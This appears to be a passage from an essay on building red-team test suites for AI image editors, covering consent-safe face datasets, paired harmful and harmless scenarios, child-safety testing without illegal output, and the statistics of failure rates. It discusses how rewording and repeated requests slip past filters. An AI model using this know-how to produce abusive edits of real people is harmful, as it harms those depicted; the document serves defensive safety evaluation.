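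FHIBE is a poor source for this purpose because of the terms in its datasheet. They restrict the dataset to evaluation and fairness work and forbid derivative works of the images, which almost certainly include edited photos. The datasheet also lists image editing among the tasks FHIBE could serve, so the terms are not entirely clear. But Sony warned participants that strangers might misuse their photos for deepfakes, and accepting that risk does not mean agreeing to let a tester make one.

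Sony's *Website Terms of Use* (2026), last updated in October, also ended the licence of everyone who had downloaded FHIBE from Sony's own site and required them to delete their copies. The dataset is now on a sharing platform, Mozilla Data Collective, under a separate licence. Testers would have to check that licence, and should ask Sony in writing before editing any photos.

A test suite can represent private people with synthetic faces, which don't belong to any real person who could be harmed. *VETO* uses them for its defamation scenarios, and needed more than 1,000 generated candidates to get 300 usable items. Other researchers can reuse such faces freely, which they can't do with most volunteers' photos.

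Invented people tend to look like what a generator typically produces when asked for an ordinary person. A system might also detect that the picture is synthetic and apply looser rules. OpenAI, for example, embeds an invisible watermark in the images its tools produce, and a safeguard could use such a mark to identify faces that might be invented. Yang and colleagues offer some reassurance. Three of the four editing systems they tested accepted human-made and AI-generated pictures at rates less than two percentage points apart, though the pictures covered many subjects and were not mainly portraits.

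The most practical suite would use synthetic faces for most requests, including every sexual one, and repeat the non-sexual requests with photos of perhaps 100 volunteers. If the system treats the volunteers' photos differently from the synthetic faces, testers should trust the volunteer results and treat the synthetic results as estimates of unknown quality.

### Checking that the model does not know them

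A volunteer belongs in the private group only if the model cannot produce her face from her name. Testers can check this as Verma and colleagues did for celebrities, by generating pictures from the name alone and comparing the faces with her real photos. They should also compare her photos with pictures generated from a few invented names, because some pictures will resemble her by chance.

A hundred pictures without a match would show that the model produces her face less than about 3 per cent of the time. Testers should repeat the check using her name with her town or employer, turning on web search if the product has it, and should run it again for each new version of the model. If the model can depict her, testers can move her to another group and keep her in the test.

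A test of public figures, by contrast, needs people whom the model can depict. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because a refusal may come from the safeguards even when the model could depict the person. A developer can check with a version that tries to carry out every request, like the one OpenAI used to test Sora 2's filters.

Synthetic faces need a different check, because a generator may accidentally produce a real person's face. Sony searched the web for matching images to catch people who had submitted stolen photos to FHIBE, and the same kind of search could find lookalikes. Hutiri and Hoag warn that these searches are not fully accurate for people, so someone should also look at the closest matches.

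### Scenarios and harmless twins

News reports overrepresent sexual images and famous victims, so testers should write scenarios based on accounts from victims, helplines, schools and employers. A group such as Offlimits, the Dutch foundation that sued xAI, probably knows of many cases that journalists haven't covered. Testers should change names, places and any other detail that could identify a victim, and ask permission to use the rest.

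UNESCO and the non-profit Humane Intelligence have published a guide to running red-teaming exercises, *Red Teaming Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Chowdhury, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025). The guide counts lived experience of abuse as a form of expertise and recommends mental health support for anyone who has to look at distressing material. It gives participants a request with blanks to fill in. In one exercise, a participant asks a chatbot to assess a pupil's ability in maths, then changes the pupil's name from a woman's to a man's and compares the answers.

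Their worked examples all use text, but the method carries over to images. The blanks would be the photo, the user's relationship to the person, the scene and the purpose. If testers change one blank at a time, they can attribute any change in the response to that blank.

The most important thing to vary in each scenario is what the request reveals about consent. Testers can write three versions. In the "stated" version, the user says that the photo shows a colleague who has not agreed. In the "implied" version, some detail suggests that the colleague has not agreed. In the "absent" version, the system receives only the photo and the requested edit. The Reuters reporters used stated versions, and WIRED got different results without them, which suggests how much this information can affect the outcome.

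Each harmful scenario also needs a matching harmless request, for a similar edit that the system should allow, so that the suite measures over-refusal.

| Harm | How a request might imply it | Harmless twin |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher appears to drink in class | The user wants it to look as if a pupil took the picture secretly | The teacher wants a joke picture for his own retirement party |
| A colleague looks ridiculous | The user mentions that the whole office will see it before she does | The user wants the same joke about himself |
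| A woman appears in a bikini | The photo is a screenshot of somebody else's profile | A shopper wants to see swimwear on herself |
| A woman appears to ask her father for money | The user wants her to sound frightened and to tell nobody | The woman is making a birthday message for her father |

The harmless twins should use the same photos as the harmful requests, because the picture affects how often a system refuses an innocent edit. Based on Yang and colleagues' figures, Google's system blocked about 11 per cent of harmless edits to safe pictures with a risky theme, but only 3.6 per cent of the same edits to everyday photos. For OpenAI's system, the figures were 7 and 0.7 per cent. A suite that paired abusive edits of party photos with harmless edits of landscapes would therefore make a system look better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones than it is.

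Small changes in wording can also affect the result. OpenAI's moderation tool gave two of Yang and colleagues' openly unsafe instructions the same score, but OpenAI's system refused one every time and accepted the other a third of the time. Testers should word every scenario in at least three ways, or they may only be measuring the response to a single word.

*VETO* dropped every item on which its two reviewers disagreed. This produces clean scores, but in a harassment suite it would remove many of the borderline jokes and insults that private people face. Such a suite could keep the disputed items in a separate set and report how often the system allows them, without counting either allowing or refusing them as an error.

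### Testing the protection of children

Directly testing whether a generator will sexualise a child's photo can be a crime, but testers can learn a lot without producing an illegal image. One way is to score only whether a request is allowed or refused, as Yang and colleagues did. In their test, however, an accepted request still produced an image, which would be unacceptable here.

A developer would need to disconnect the generator, pass the request and a harmless picture of an invented child through all the checks that run before generation, and record the decision. Lawyers should approve the written requests first, because the law in some countries may also cover text. This does not test the filter on finished images, which is the last safeguard when the others fail.

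Testers can check the whole system with harmless requests in place of harmful ones. For example, OpenAI's 2025 generator had a rule against editing any photo of a realistic child, which a tester could have checked by asking for a new background. If the system made the edit, it would have failed to detect the child, but the resulting image would have been harmless.

The developer of a product that allows harmless edits of children's photos could add a temporary rule to a test copy, for example that it may put party hats on adults but not on children. Every safeguard would then have to consider both the person's age and the content of the picture, as it must for sexual images. Enforcing the party hat rule would not prove that the system blocks sexual images of children, since developers train their filters far more heavily on sexual images. But if the system enforced the rule for young children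 and not for 16-year-olds, the developer would know that it detects age poorly, which would also weaken its safeguards against sexual images.

Testers should split results by apparent age, with older teenagers separate from small children. Tests for mockery and false accusations do not need adults as stand-ins for minors, because the law does not generally stop testers from checking whether a system will make an invented 15-year-old look foolish. Testers should avoid sexual requests about young-looking adults unless the generator is off, because the output could look like a child.

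### Scoring likeness and harm separately

A picture harms a particular person only if it is recognisably of her and shows something harmful. Testers should measure and record these two things separately.

To measure likeness, software converts each face into a long list of numbers, so that two photos of one person give similar lists. Testers then choose a similarity threshold above which two faces count as the same person. FHIBE would be useful for setting this threshold because it has about six photos of each main participant, and Hutiri and Hoag name face verification as one of its uses. Testers could choose the threshold at which only one in 1,000 pairs of photos of different people match, then check how many pairs of photos of the same person still match.

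Face software also misses some of what friends and relatives notice. A colleague can recognise a woman from her hair, her tattoo or the desk behind her, even if the generator has altered her face. For the volunteer set, testers could ask each volunteer whether people who know them would recognise them in the picture. For video, testers would also need to compare many frames and the voice.

In *VETO*, an AI model gave each result a single yes or no that covered the requested edit, the person's identity, unwanted changes and visual defects. That suits a study of whether an image protection works, but a "no" does not show whether the problem was the face or the scene. To justify using a general AI model to judge faces, the researchers cite a test in which GPT-4 was right in 93.5 per cent of 1,000 comparisons, though that still means about one error in every 15.

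The AI judge was also stricter than people. For edits within the original scene, made with one editing model and no protection, it accepted 79 per cent as successful, while human raters accepted 89 per cent. In a safety test, such a judge would miss some harmful images that people would find convincing.

Zhu and colleagues offer a better way to score harm, using AI judges to rate how fully an image showed the harmful content and, separately, how well it would work for its harmful purpose. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 averaged 4.93 and 4.20 out of 5 on these ratings, so some images contained everything the user wanted but would have been less useful to an abuser. On 300 images, the AI judges ranked the images much as three human raters did, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.94.

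For private people, the judge also needs facts that are not in the picture. Each person in the test suite should have a short fact sheet saying, for example, that he has never drunk at work and has not agreed to the edit. The judge sees the sheet, the original photo, the request and the result, while the system under test sees only what a real user would provide. The judge can then correctly count the picture of the teacher with his glass of wine as harmful, even if the system could not have known those facts.

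### How many requests are enough?

OpenAI's results for sexual content in ChatGPT Images 2.5 show how little a small test can establish. The Sunburst version's 0.52 per cent failure rate is consistent with one unsafe image in 193 prompts. For one failure in 193, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 2.9 per cent, so the true failure rate could be many times lower than the reported rate or more than five times higher.

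A generator with a perfect score may also still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent requests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5 per cent when *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A tester who sees no failures in 193 requests can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 1.6 per cent. To show that it is below 0.1 per cent, the tester needs about 3,000 requests without a failure.

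Comparing two groups takes more requests still. Suppose a system fails on 1 per cent of requests about famous people and 3 per cent of those about unknown people. Testers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, and at most a 5 per cent chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. The number of requests per group is then approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97] ÷ (0.03 − 0.01)²

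which comes to about 770, or 1,540 in all. The first two numbers set the 5 per cent and the 80 per cent, and the bracket measures how much the results vary by chance.

Testers can reduce this by running each scenario twice, once with a famous face and once with an unknown one, and applying McNemar's test. The test counts only the pairs in which one request fails and the other succeeds, because the other pairs provide no evidence of a difference. If fame made no difference, each counted pair would be equally likely to go either way. With six such pairs, the chance that all would go the same way is about 3 per cent. With five, it is about 6 per cent, which just misses the usual 5 per cent threshold.

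The saving depends on how similar the failures are. If every scenario that gets through for a famous person also gets through for an unknown one, about 390 pairs (780 requests) are enough. If the failures are unrelated, testers need about 770 pairs and save nothing. The number needed is probably in between, because an instruction that gets past the safeguards with one face will often get past them with another.

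| What testers want to show | Harmful requests needed |
|---|---|
| Failure rate below 1%, with no failures seen | About 300 |
| Failure rate below 0.1%, with no failures seen | About 3,000 |
| 1% against 3%, with different requests for each group | About 770 per group, 1,540 in all |
| 1% against 3%, paired, with every famous failure shared | About 390 pairs, 780 in all |

OpenAI already uses McNemar's test to compare versions of its product on the same prompts. In the row for sexual content, Images 2.0 had only four failures. Even if the new version, Sunburst, had had none, the test would have given a p-value of 0.125, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. With so few failures, OpenAI could not have shown a significant reduction.

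These figures assume that each request provides independent evidence. Testers should run each request several times because the answer can vary, but repeats add less information than new scenarios. If testers run 600 scenarios five times each and the five runs always agree, 3,000 results without a failure count as only 600, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

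Comparing many categories also makes false positives more likely. Three groups and five kinds of harm give 15 results, and even if the system treated everyone alike, there would be a better than even chance that at least one looked significant. OpenAI notes that its significance tests do not correct for this. Testers should choose the one or two comparisons they care about most before they start, and treat the rest as leads for a later test.

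When a system rarely fails, grading errors can outnumber its real failures. A grader that wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe results would report about 30 failures in 3,000 requests even if the system never failed. People should check every image that the grader flags and a random sample of those it passes.

### A good average can hide a weak group

The table below uses invented numbers to show how a developer might report such a test. It covers only the stated and implied versions of the requests, each paired with a matching harmless request. The range in the fourth column is the 95 per cent interval.

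| Invented example | Harmful requests | Unsafe images shown | Failure rate | Harmless twins refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures, all harms | 2,400 | 12 | 0.5% (0.3–0.9%) | 4% |
| Locally known adults, all harms | 300 | 6 | 2% (0.7–4.3%) | 5% |
| Private adults, sexual images | 300 | 2 | 0.7% (0.1–2.4%) | 15% |
| Private adults, ridicule and false misconduct | 300 | 36 | 12% (9–16%) | 2% |
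| **All requests** | **3,300** | **56** | **1.7% (1.3–2.2%)** | **4.9%** |

The failure rate for private adults targeted with ridicule or false accusations is 24 times the rate for public figures. A system card that reported only the average in the bottom row would make the product look fairly safe, because nearly three-quarters of the requests concern public figures. If the four groups counted equally, the overall failure rate would be 3.8 per cent, with no change in the system's behaviour.

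The last column helps explain the weak row. The invented system is cautious about sexual images, refusing 15 per cent of the harmless twins, but it refuses only 2 per cent for ridicule and false misconduct. Its safeguards seem to let most of these latter edits through, whether or not the abuse is evident from the request.

Neither the bottom row nor the equally weighted average predicts how many people the product will harm. *VETO* makes the same point about its own evenly balanced categories. To estimate that number, a developer would have to combine the failure rates with how often users attempt each kind of edit, which only the developer can count.

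### Cost, consent and leaks

At the prices Yang and colleagues paid for commercial systems, between 1.1 and 3.9 US cents per image, the 6,600 requests in the invented example, including the twins, would cost at most about $260. Newer models and video cost more, but the total should still be small for a large developer. Paying people to check the results is the larger expense. In the *VETO* study, ten student assistants rated 9,000 results, which suggests that a university group could afford to have people check a suite of this size.

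Collecting faces costs much more. Sony spent about $308,500 to collect the FHIBE images, or roughly $156 per person, and another $450,000 on quality checks, lawyers and a platform. Neither figure includes the work of 25 Sony staff. At that rate per person, photos of 100 volunteers would cost about $16,000, though a small project would still need legal advice and secure storage. Cost is a reasonable excuse for an academic group to use only synthetic faces, but not for a large developer.

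People depicted in a test suite must be able to withdraw their consent even after testing ends. FHIBE's participants can withdraw at any time. Sony then has 30 days to deal with the request, after which it issues a new version of the dataset and tells users to delete the old one. A smaller suite could do the same, but each withdrawal would make it harder to compare new results with old ones. The synthetic set would stay fixed for long-term comparison, while the volunteers could change from year to year.

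Leaks are a more serious danger, because a successful attack produces a convincing fake of a real person. An outside tester who uses a closed model also sends the volunteer's photo to the developer, which may keep it. Testers should ask for an account that retains no data, delete the pictures as soon as they have scored them, and store names separately. They should protect the numerical description of each face as carefully as the photo, since it can also identify someone.

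Publishing a test set can also make it less reliable. If its photos and captions end up in a later model's training data, the model may learn the volunteers' faces, and they will no longer be unknown to it. Developers could also tune their filters to the published requests. Testers can reduce both problems by publishing the synthetic images but keeping the volunteers' photos and some of the scenarios private.

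It is harder to decide how much of the wording to publish. The *VETO* researchers plan to release all 300 of their instructions under a licence that forbids using them on real people. They argue that the instructions are plain requests any abuser could write. This argument is convincing for open models, which have no filter to evade. For a product with safeguards, a list of the requests that succeeded would show abusers what works, so testers should give the list to the developer first and publish only the categories and scores.

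### Can a single request reveal harassment?

The absent versions raise the most serious doubt about this approach, because they make the harmful request and its twin identical. A system that blocks 30 per cent of one will also block 30 per cent of the other, and neither answer should be scored as a mistake.

A developer could refuse all such edits, but if one in 1,000 of these requests is malicious, a full ban would turn away 999 innocent users for every abuser it stopped. That might be reasonable for edits that put strangers in bikinis and absurd for edits that add a glass of wine. The test can't determine whether a ban is justified, but it can measure how often a product refuses these edits by default. Testers should report that rate separately for famous and unknown people so that others can judge it.

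This limit does not apply to the stated and implied versions, so a suite can use them to measure failures like Grok's in the Reuters test for any harm, including harms that are not visible in the picture.

Some evidence of harassment also appears only over time. One mocking edit of a woman's photo could be a joke between friends, but twenty in a week, each a little crueller than the last, are more likely to be a harassment campaign. Testers can write fixed sequences of requests about one face, spread them over several sessions, and record when the system stops complying. A harmless sequence for comparison would be someone editing many photos of a partner for a wedding album.

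To detect a sequence of requests that spans several sessions, a developer would have to recognise when the same face reappears. That would mean storing face data about people who never signed up for its product and cannot know that it holds their data. Comparing only one user's uploads over a few days would be less intrusive, but it would miss a group of pupils who each make one picture of the same classmate.
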